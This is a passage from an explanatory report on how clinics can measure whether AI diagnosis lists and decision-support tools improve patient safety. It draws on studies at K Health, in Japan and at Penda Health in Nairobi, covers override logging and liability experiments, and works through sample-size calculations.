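| AI potentially harmful | 2.8% (1.4 to 5.2) |
| Physician potentially harmful | 4.6% (2.9 to 7.3) |

Most of the ties must be visits in which the AI and the physician had made the same decisions. If reviewers graded them equally in all 262 of those visits, the AI was better in about 48% of the disagreements, the physician was better in 26%, and they tied in 26%. Physicians who departed from the AI's advice therefore did at least as well as the AI in just over half of those visits. The difference in potentially harmful decisions could be due to chance.

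About two-thirds of the AI's net lead came from visits for urinary symptoms, which made up only a fifth of the total. Reviewers preferred the AI in 40.8% of those visits and the physician in 9.2%. The figures were much closer for respiratory symptoms, such as the woman's cough (15.9% and 11.7%), and equal for vaginal symptoms. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), co-author Joshua Pevnick says the AI was especially good at spotting urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggesting a culture before treatment. This is useful, but it is a different skill from ranking diagnoses.

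The reviewers' reasons show the same thing. They cover 111 disagreements in which at least one side's decisions were inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 64% of these and the physician in 36%. The table gives the main reasons, as shares of the 111.

| Reviewers preferred the AI because the physician | Share | Reviewers preferred the physician because | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
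| Omitted a test, or treated without one | 22.8% | The AI sent someone to the emergency department needlessly | 8.0% |
| Departed from guidelines, for example by giving antibiotics for a virus | 16.3% | The patient's story changed after the chat, or was inconsistent | 6.2% |
| Omitted an in-person referral | 15.2% | The AI omitted an in-person referral | 5.9% |
| Overlooked a risk factor or warning sign | 4.4% | The AI's diagnosis was wrong, for example because it didn't fit what the video showed | 4.4% |
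| Ordered an inappropriate test | 2.1% | The AI overlooked a risk factor or warning sign | 3.1% |

Few of these reasons concern the diagnosis itself. Physicians missed warning signs such as breathlessness in patients with cold symptoms and eye pain in contact-lens wearers. The AI missed a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and became breathless when lying down.

### Why the verdict is uncertain

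Physicians had to scroll down to reach the AI's suggestions, so they may not have seen the advice they appeared to override. Caroline Goldzweig, another co-author, calls this "the major uncertainty" of the study. If most never looked, the disagreements reflect how physicians decide unaided, and a better display might help a good deal. Zeltzer and colleagues lean towards this view and consider their results a conservative estimate of the AI's potential. But if the physicians read the advice and rejected it, moving it to the top of the screen would change much less.

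The reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the AI because its notes and the physicians' notes had different formats. They also read transcripts instead of watching the videos, so they missed anything the physician saw but did not mention. The top grade required following guidelines, which favored the AI because it has guideline-based rules built in. Even with shared grading criteria, 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third reviewer.

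K Health paid for the study, its employees helped conduct the reviews, and the company and Cedars-Sinai run the clinic as a joint venture. Authors from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai led the interpretation. Nobody followed up with the patients, so a physician who skipped a urine culture could get a low grade even if the patient recovered in two days.

The study also left out the 133 possible emergencies in which the AI withheld its advice. These probably included many of the patients for whom a mistake would have been most serious. The AI's net lead over the physicians was only about 44 visits, so the lead would have disappeared if the AI had also given advice in those 133 visits and the physicians had done better in a net 44 of them.

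*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw all of an AI's predictions with others who saw only some. Showing only some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. A clinic should therefore also review the visits in which its software gave no prediction.

### What to record at each visit

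The clinic could have avoided several of these gaps by keeping a fuller log. The table shows what that log would need to include, with entries for a visit by the coughing woman.

| What to record | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The list, the model version and when the clinician opened it | Was there anything to override? | Opened five minutes into the visit; pneumonia third |
| The clinician's view before opening it | Did she change her mind? | Acute bronchitis |
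| The final diagnosis | Did she override the list? | Pneumonia |
| Her reason | Did she know something the software didn't? | Breathless on the stairs, not mentioned in the chat |
| Later revisions, with dates | Who was right? | X-ray two days later confirms pneumonia |

An ordinary comparison of the list with the final diagnosis would record this visit only as agreement. The log also shows that the clinician changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after opening the list, and that new information from the patient may have contributed. It shows that she opened the list, but not whether she read it carefully. The clinic also has to keep the original diagnosis when someone revises it, or there will be no record of the mistake.

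Clinicians can choose the reason for an override from a short menu: the patient said something new, the examination showed something, a test came back, or the clinician weighed the same facts differently. Only the last is a direct disagreement with the software. Without a recorded reason, a clinic can't interpret visits like the at least 16 at K Health in which the blinded panel backed a listed diagnosis that the clinician had not chosen.

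Clinicians should also give a reason when they agree with the list. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, tells physicians to document why they departed from an AI's advice, but only to be prepared to explain why they followed it. Clinicians who have to type a reason only when they disagree can save time by agreeing. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI advice before it enters the medical record, which would even out the effort.

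American rules for record software require less. ONC, the federal office that sets them, has required certified systems to let users export feedback on decision support. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, and the user, date and location. That leaves out the clinician's earlier view and any later revision. The requirement applies to "evidence-based" tools, as ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains, so it may not cover a list from a machine-learning model.

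The rules are also getting looser. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a final rule from October 2026 removes 14 certification criteria and the "model cards" that described AI tools to their users. A clinic that wants a full log should require one in its vendor contract.

### Reviewing the visits where everyone agreed

A clinic that reviews only overrides will never find the mistakes that the list and the clinician share.

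Zeltzer and colleagues avoided the problem at a reasonable cost by reviewing a random 85 of the 262 agreed visits. Each of the 85 then had to represent 262 / 85 = 3.08 visits, while each disagreement represented only itself. The estimated number of harmful decisions is therefore

harmful disagreements + 3.08 × harmful agreed visits in the sample.

Reviewers judged both the AI's advice and the physician's decisions potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits, or about eight. That is nearly two-thirds of the roughly 13 visits in which the AI's advice was potentially harmful. In some of the eight, the AI and the physician may have disagreed and made different errors. A review of overrides would have missed any in which they agreed. The 1.8% estimate is rough, since the eight weighted visits could come from as few as three charts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 4.4%.

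A clinic can use the same method. Suppose its clinicians override the AI in 150 visits a month and agree with it in 850, and staff have time to review 100 charts. The clinic picks 50 at random from each group, so each reviewed override represents 3 visits and each reviewed agreement represents 17. Reviewers find 10 wrong diagnoses among the overrides and 2 among the agreements.

| | Visits | Reviewed | Wrong diagnoses found | Weight | Estimated total |
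|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 150 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Agreed visits | 850 | 50 | 2 | 17 | 34 |

The overrides look five times as error-prone, but the agreed visits probably contain about as many mistakes in total because there are so many more of them. With only two mistakes found, the true number among the agreed visits could be from about 4 to 116, so the clinic should combine several months of reviews before drawing conclusions.

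Random samples this small will rarely include a pulmonary embolism, so the clinic should also review every agreed visit after which someone changed the diagnosis to a dangerous one. It has to count these visits separately, because giving each a weight of 17 would greatly exaggerate the total.

Reviewers should not know whose decisions they are grading. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, an older study of drug alerts, reviewers checked 300 overrides, two-thirds of them from frequent overriders, without knowing any prescriber's override rate. For diagnosis lists, someone could also rewrite the clinicians' and the AI's decisions in the same format, which might have kept the Cedars-Sinai reviewers from recognizing the AI's.

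### When the override rate falls

An override rate can fall because the lists have improved or because clinicians have stopped checking them, so a fall doesn't prove improvement, though a vendor may present it that way. In the table below, the rate falls from 15.0% to 10.2% in both cases, again with 1,000 visits a year.

| | Last year | This year, better lists | This year, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
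| Wrong lists | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| Right lists overridden | 40 | 43 | 27 |
| Wrong lists overridden | 110 | 59 | 75 |
| Override rate | 15.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Wrong lists followed | 40 | 21 | 75 |

With better lists, the number of patients whose clinician follows a wrong list falls by about half. With less checking, it nearly doubles.

Clinicians' views before they open the lists help show whether the lists have improved or clinicians are checking them less. If the lists have improved, they should match those earlier views more often than last year. If clinicians are checking less, the lists will match about as often as before, but more clinicians will switch to a listed diagnosis after seeing it. The sample of visits where the clinician agreed with the list provides a second test, because less checking produces more mistakes in those visits.

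Both explanations are plausible. Chanda and colleagues found that newer models made fewer mistakes, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, which seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* raises the risk that clinicians may also lose the skill to catch errors if they seldom practise it. Their view before opening the list would then be a poorer check, because it would be wrong more often.

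The mix of patients may also have changed. If an advertising campaign brings in more people with bladder infections, overrides will fall even though neither the software nor the clinicians have changed. Kueper says a clinic has to monitor changes in who uses the service and in how patients answer the chat. Comparing override rates separately for each symptom removes much of this effect.

### How jurors judge an override

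Clinicians may also override the AI less often because they fear being sued. There are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, support for the patient fell from 50% to about a third if participants were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

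The same group then varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Both radiologists in the scenarios missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of mock jurors faulted the one who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for the one who had also read it beforehand. Recording the clinician's view before the AI's result appears may therefore offer some legal protection as well as better data.

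Two other experiments looked at treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and added German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7.

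| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to give standard care. That physician also gave an unusual dose, so the low rating partly reflects the treatment. The first and last rows give the fairest test of the AI's influence, because in both the patient got the standard dose and was harmed. Americans rated the physician 1.2 points lower in 2020, and 0.4 points lower in 2023, if the AI had advised against that dose. The difference may be shrinking, but two separate samples can't establish a trend. Among German physicians the difference was too small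 to be reliable.

Both Tobia and colleagues and Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law is less of a barrier to following AI than legal scholars had feared. This implies that the law may also discourage justified overrides, since physicians seem to be judged less harshly for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice. Patients may get unnecessary scans as a result.

None of these experiments used a ranked list, and ranked lists raise a further problem. If the coughing woman's clinician records bronchitis, the second item, the clinician has agreed with the list. But if the woman turns out to have pneumonia, her lawyer can still point out that it was third. This will happen more often with longer lists, and no clinician can test every patient for everything on them. The clinician's best defence would probably be a note of why she ruled out pneumonia, together with figures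 for how often the software lists it needlessly.

### Retraining on diagnoses the list has influenced

Developers also use clinicians' recorded diagnoses to improve the software. K Health trained its original models on outside data. On November 8, 2022, partway through the 102,059-visit study, it released a new version, trained on diagnoses from its own clinic, for six urinary and genital conditions in women. The list then included the clinician's diagnosis in 98.0% of visits for those conditions, up from 96.6%. Zeltzer and colleagues see this as a sign that the AI can improve over time.

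The table shows four of the six conditions. The last two columns give each condition's share of all visits for the six, calculated from the study's case counts.

| Recorded diagnosis | On the list before | On the list after | Share of visits before | Share of visits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder infection | 99.0% | 99.4% | 72.6% | 65.5% |
| Vaginal yeast infection | 94.8% | 97.5% | 10.7% | 13.9% |
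| Bacterial vaginosis | 78.6% | 95.2% | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Vulvovaginitis | 96.3% | 79.8% | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| All six | 96.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |

The rate for vulvovaginitis, an inflammation of the vulva and vagina, fell by more than 16 points from 96.3%. The label had covered all vaginal conditions, but the new version excluded yeast infections and bacterial vaginosis, which Zeltzer and colleagues think may explain the fall. If they are right, the old rate was high partly because the category was so broad, and the fall doesn't show that the software got worse.

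The mix of diagnoses that clinicians recorded also changed. Bacterial vaginosis nearly doubled as a share of these visits, while vulvovaginitis fell by more than half. Different patients may have come to the clinic, or clinicians may have begun using the new list's more specific labels. If the six diagnoses had kept their old proportions, the new version's rate would have been 97.6%, so about a quarter of the improvement came from this change in mix.

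All of these are agreement rates. Incorporation bias can inflate them, and each round of retraining can make the bias worse. Suppose 100 coughing patients have early pneumonia, and clinicians working alone would recognize it in 70. The software leaves pneumonia off the lists of 40 of these patients. Clinicians working alone would have recognized it in 28 of the 40, but for 10 of those 28 they see "bronchitis" on the list and record that instead.

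The clinic's records now contain 60 cases of pneumonia instead of 70. The other 10 are labelled bronchitis, and they resemble the patients whose pneumonia the software already missed. A model trained on these records will give such patients a higher probability of bronchitis, and may leave pneumonia off more lists. The diagnoses of clinicians who follow those lists then become the next round of training data. With each round, clinicians agree with the software more often while it gets worse at finding pneumonia.

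The loop can also help, because a list that reminds clinicians of correct diagnoses improves the records too. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on data influenced by its earlier output can make it more useful overall while amplifying its biases. The experiments covered images and language, not medicine, and the biases grew less when the model's outputs were well calibrated. According to Cedars-Sinai, K Health's co-founder Ran Shaul describes everyday care as an "always-on reinforcement learning mechanism" for the AI, so the company has reason to watch for amplified bias.

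A developer can weaken the loop by training on diagnoses that the list did not influence, such as those a later test confirmed. It can also hide the list in a random 5% of visits until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, then reveal it so that the patient still benefits. At K Health's volume, that would have produced about 5,000 uninfluenced diagnoses in four months. The developer could train on some of them and use the rest to compare the old and new versions on the same patients, with the same definition of each condition.

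## Finding out whether patients are safer

A correct diagnosis protects a patient only if it changes her care in time. If an AI's list prompts a clinician to correctly diagnose a woman's cough as pneumonia instead of bronchitis, measured accuracy rises even if she gets an antibiotic three days late or not at all.

Accuracy figures also give a missed pulmonary embolism the same weight as a missed case of reflux. They leave out the harm to people who don't have a disease on the list, such as a patient with a cold who has an unnecessary scan because "pulmonary embolism" was on hers.

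A diagnosis may not lead to treatment. In a Kenyan trial described below, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 adults, and only 59 of them (21%) started treatment. Some of the others may have been right to wait for a second reading, but a study that measured only diagnoses would have counted all 285 as successes.

### Scoring a list by harm

A harm score gives each missed condition a weight for the damage that missing it does:

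harm score = sum of (weight × number of patients whose condition the list missed).

The example below compares two invented products on the same 1,000 patients with a cough. A miss counts 1 point for a mild condition, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one.

| True condition | Patients | Missed by A | Missed by B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as a cold | 900 | 50 | 110 | 50 | 110 |
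| Moderate, such as asthma | 80 | 20 | 16 | 160 | 128 |
| Severe, such as pulmonary embolism | 20 | 15 | 4 | 360 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85 | 130 | 570 | 334 |

Product A has the higher top-five accuracy, 91.5% against 87.0%, but its harm score is about 70% higher because it misses 15 of the 20 severe conditions.

The weights are a matter of judgement, so a buyer should check whether the result depends on them. Here it hardly does, since B would still be safer if moderate and severe misses had the same weight, provided that weight was more than 4.

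A developer could eliminate the severe misses by putting pulmonary embolism on every list, so the score also needs points for unnecessary tests. B leads by 236 points, so if each unnecessary scan counts as 1 point, B loses its lead once it causes 236 more unnecessary scans than A per 1,000 patients.

The score counts the conditions that the list leaves out, but clinicians will catch some of those anyway. A better estimate of the harm to patients comes from multiplying each miss by the chance that the clinician also misses the condition, as measured in a test where clinicians are given wrong lists.

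### What NOHARM found about omissions

The weights in the example come from NOHARM, a benchmark that scores medical advice by its potential for harm (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, *First, do NOHARM*, 2025). It is based on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Leaving out an appropriate action counts as an omission, and recommending a harmful one counts as a commission.

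The mid-2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could have caused severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for even the worst system.

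These figures don't carry over directly to ranked lists, because NOHARM scores whole management plans. Many of its omissions concern counselling and follow-up, and the automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the advice only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in real care. They chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these kept the ranking of models stable, not to measure how much worse a severe miss is for a patient, so a clinic should set its own weights.

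Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 American generalists wrote plans for six cases each, some with GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's advice.

Later benchmarks suggest caution about any single harm score. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from omissions in each of 60 scenarios from 0 (none) to 4 (worst). GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios and 4 on another, so an average would hide the scenario in which it was most dangerous. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models as judges, cites a study in which language models hardly agreed on absolute scores (0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). NOHARM's grader agreed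 with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, probably because it only had to match advice to a list of actions that experts had already rated.

### Finding missed diagnoses in records

Benchmarks measure potential harm, and so did the reviewers at Cedars-Sinai. Researchers can find patients who were actually harmed by searching medical records for people who went home with a minor diagnosis and soon returned with a serious one.

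Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, explain how to find out whether patients are safer, using dizziness and stroke as an example. Most dizzy patients have something harmless. According to *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke*, stroke accounts for 3.2–5.5% of acute cases. But when a doctor mistakes a small stroke for an inner-ear problem, a major stroke can follow within days.

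The analysis can run in either direction:

- **Looking back** starts with the serious disease. Among about 190,000 patients in hospital with a stroke, an unexpectedly large number had gone home from an emergency department with "benign" dizziness in the previous two weeks. Earlier visits for back or abdominal pain showed no such pattern.
- **Looking forward** starts with the symptom. Among about 30,000 patients who went home with "benign" dizziness, stroke admissions were unusually common over the next month and then declined. Heart attacks stayed at their normal rate, so these patients were not simply in poor health generally.

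Researchers can trace records back from a serious diagnosis to find which symptoms doctors misread, or forward from a visit to measure how often this happens. To evaluate a diagnosis list, a clinic might follow 50,000 patients who went home with a cough and no serious diagnosis. If 70 of them are admitted to hospital with a pulmonary embolism in the next 30 days, and the normal number for such a group is 10, the excess of 60 is an estimate of the missed embolisms that led to admission. The clinic can then check whether the excess shrinks after it introduces the list, preferably by comparing its results with those of clinics that don't have one.

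The group should consist of everyone who reported a cough, whatever the clinician diagnosed. Otherwise the list can change who is in the group. If clinicians write "asthma" instead of "bronchitis" because of the list, an analysis of patients with bronchitis will compare different kinds of people before and after the list was introduced.

The method needs a lot of data. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 harmful events, which would take 50,000 to 100,000 visits at a rate of one event per 1,000 visits. Some patients also return to a different hospital, and a clinic that searches only its own records would miss them. In one study of a type of brain bleed, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients went to a different hospital when they returned.

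The analysis also counts only mistakes that led to a serious event. Fewer than 20% of people with a minor stroke or a temporary blockage have a major stroke within 90 days, so the analysis probably finds at most one in five missed diagnoses. It works poorly for slow diseases such as diabetes, where the harm is spread over years.

A smaller clinic can use electronic triggers, rules that flag records for a person to review, such as those of patients who return unexpectedly within a few days. In children's emergency departments, more than half of the missed or delayed diagnoses identified this way had harmed the child, according to *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*. Of those 41 children, 29 had to be admitted to hospital or stay there longer, and one had permanent harm. But triggers also flag many charts with nothing wrong in them.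 *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes discarding charts before review if the earlier symptom could not plausibly have come from the later disease.

### Unexpected admissions in Japan

One study has looked for diagnostic errors among patients whose doctors had a ranked list. Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, reviewed 146 patients whom a Japanese hospital admitted unexpectedly within 14 days of an outpatient visit between July 2019 and June 2020. Before the visit, each patient answered about 20 questions from AI Monshin, which gave the doctor a summary and ten ranked diagnoses. More than 1,400 Japanese facilities use the product, according to *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*.

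Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 16 of the 146 cases (11.0%, 95% interval 6.4 to 17.2). Fourteen of the errors caused temporary harm, usually a new or longer hospital stay, and none caused death or permanent harm. The median time from the visit to the right diagnosis was three days.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Diagnostic errors |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of ten | 69 | 5 (7.2%) |
| Not on the list | 69 | 11 (15.9%) |

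The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the paper's discussion section gets its direction wrong. Even a real difference would not show that the lists prevented errors, because the software probably does best on cases that doctors also find easy.

The list included the right diagnosis in five of the errors, but ranked it among the first five items in only two. In the other three, it was eighth, ninth and tenth, so a five-item list would have left it out. One of the 11 unlisted conditions was a pulmonary embolism in a 77-year-old woman with palpitations. Her doctor diagnosed heart failure, which was tenth on the list.

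Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the software may have reduced errors, because earlier studies of similar patients had found error rates of 13.7% and 20.9%. This comparison is weak evidence because the earlier studies took place in other hospitals with other reviewers, and theirs had no group of patients whose doctors worked without the software. Their study also included only patients who were admitted, so if the list helped a doctor recognize pneumonia early enough to treat it at home, that patient was not counted.

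### Warnings in Nairobi

The largest studies of patient outcomes come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, and they did not test a ranked list. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes a decision before getting feedback on it, much like in the earlier experiments where clinicians saw the list late.

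*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen about half of the clinicians in each clinic to get the AI tool. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

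| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

The figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the gain may be better documentation of the same care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were authors.

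Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of safety. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicines they expect. If a clinic counted visits to competitors as a sign of harm, prescribing needless antibiotics would make its care look safer.

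### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, smaller but more independent, that ran from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

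Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment matters because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. For example, one supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. The adjusted result corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

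Raters were more likely to judge the diagnosis in the notes appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74), but the trial showed no measurable gain for patients.

One likely reason is that clinicians often disregarded some or all of the advice in the warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In the earlier study, Penda had coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% before the coaching to 13% afterwards. The randomized trial added no such incentives.

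Two weeks may also be too short to detect some harms. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her notice a sign of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A missed defect like this might not cause trouble for months, so a 14-day trial could easily fail to count it, though one case can't show how often such misses happen.

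University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Reviewers found no serious events caused by the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The interval for the odds ratio (0.30 to 1.94) is compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the odds to a near doubling.

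### How many visits a trial needs

Suppose clinicians miss a dangerous diagnosis in 1 of every 1,000 visits, and a good list would halve that to 1 in 2,000. For a trial that compares two equal groups of visits, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005,

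n = 7.84 × 0.0014988 / 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000.

Even with 94,000 visits across the trial's two groups, the expected number of dangerous misses would be only about 47 in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

| Misses without the list | Misses with it | Visits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 4,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 4,700 |

K Health completed 117,795 visits in four months, so a large telehealth company could run the first of these trials. Finding out what happened to every patient would be harder. If a quarter of the missed diagnoses were discovered only at hospitals outside the trial, the trial would need about 63,000 visits per group.

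The trial would need even more visits if it assigned clinicians, instead of individual visits, to use the list. One careless clinician can account for several misses, so 100 patients of the same clinician provide less information than 100 patients of different ones. The Kenyan trial allowed for this by multiplying its sample by 1.5, assuming about 90 patients per clinician. The same multiplier here gives 70,500 visits and about 780 clinicians per group. Using fewer clinicians with more patients each would require a larger multiplier.

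Researchers can avoid most of this problem by having the software show the list in a random half of each clinician's visits. But clinicians may learn from the lists and do better in the other half too, which would hide part of the benefit. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from their tool. The share of visits in which its first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't.

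### When the trial is too large to run

A clinic with 1,000 visits a month would need almost eight years to reach 94,000. It can still introduce the list in stages and look for harm at each one, as Penda did with its tool.

Penda's quality team first reviewed 100 outputs of an early version. The team had too little information to rate one of them and found none of the other 99 unsafe, though by the rule of three the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be as high as 3%. Penda later ran the tool in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without displaying them. A clinic can record diagnosis lists in the same way and compare them with what later happened to the patients. It should decide beforehand whether someone will read the hidden lists and call patients back. In Penda's comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts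 that were not displayed.

Another death occurred in the group with the tool during the first month. The tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen for the patient, an infant, but the software did not yet display such alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The first stage with real patients should therefore be small enough for someone to check every day that the display works.

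An enriched sample contains more high-risk patients than the clinic normally sees. If dangerous misses are ten times as common among them, the trial needs only about a tenth as many visits, as the last row of the table above shows. Age is one way to choose these patients. In the Japanese study, reviewers found errors in 15 of 96 patients aged 65 or over and in 1 of 50 younger ones. But the clinic also needs an ordinary sample to measure how many healthy people get unnecessary scans because of the list.

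Once everyone has the list, the clinic can monitor steps in care that are much more common than serious harm. For example, if the list is helping patients with a cough, more of those who are breathless should have their oxygen measured, those with pneumonia should be treated sooner, and the number of scans doctors order for each embolism they find should not rise much.

The clinic should also write down in advance what would make it switch the list off. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping, although there was no formal rule for stopping early for benefit. A simple rule for harm is to compare the number of dangerous misses with the number expected, here 1 per 1,000 visits.

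| Visits so far | Misses expected | Pause the list at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of pausing if the true rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

At 5,000 visits, the rule would fail to detect a doubling of dangerous misses almost half the time. A lower threshold would detect more of these increases but cause more false alarms, which may be acceptable when a pause only means that clinicians work without the list for a few weeks. Some events should lead to a pause even if they happen only once, such as a death after the software failed to display a diagnosis it had produced.
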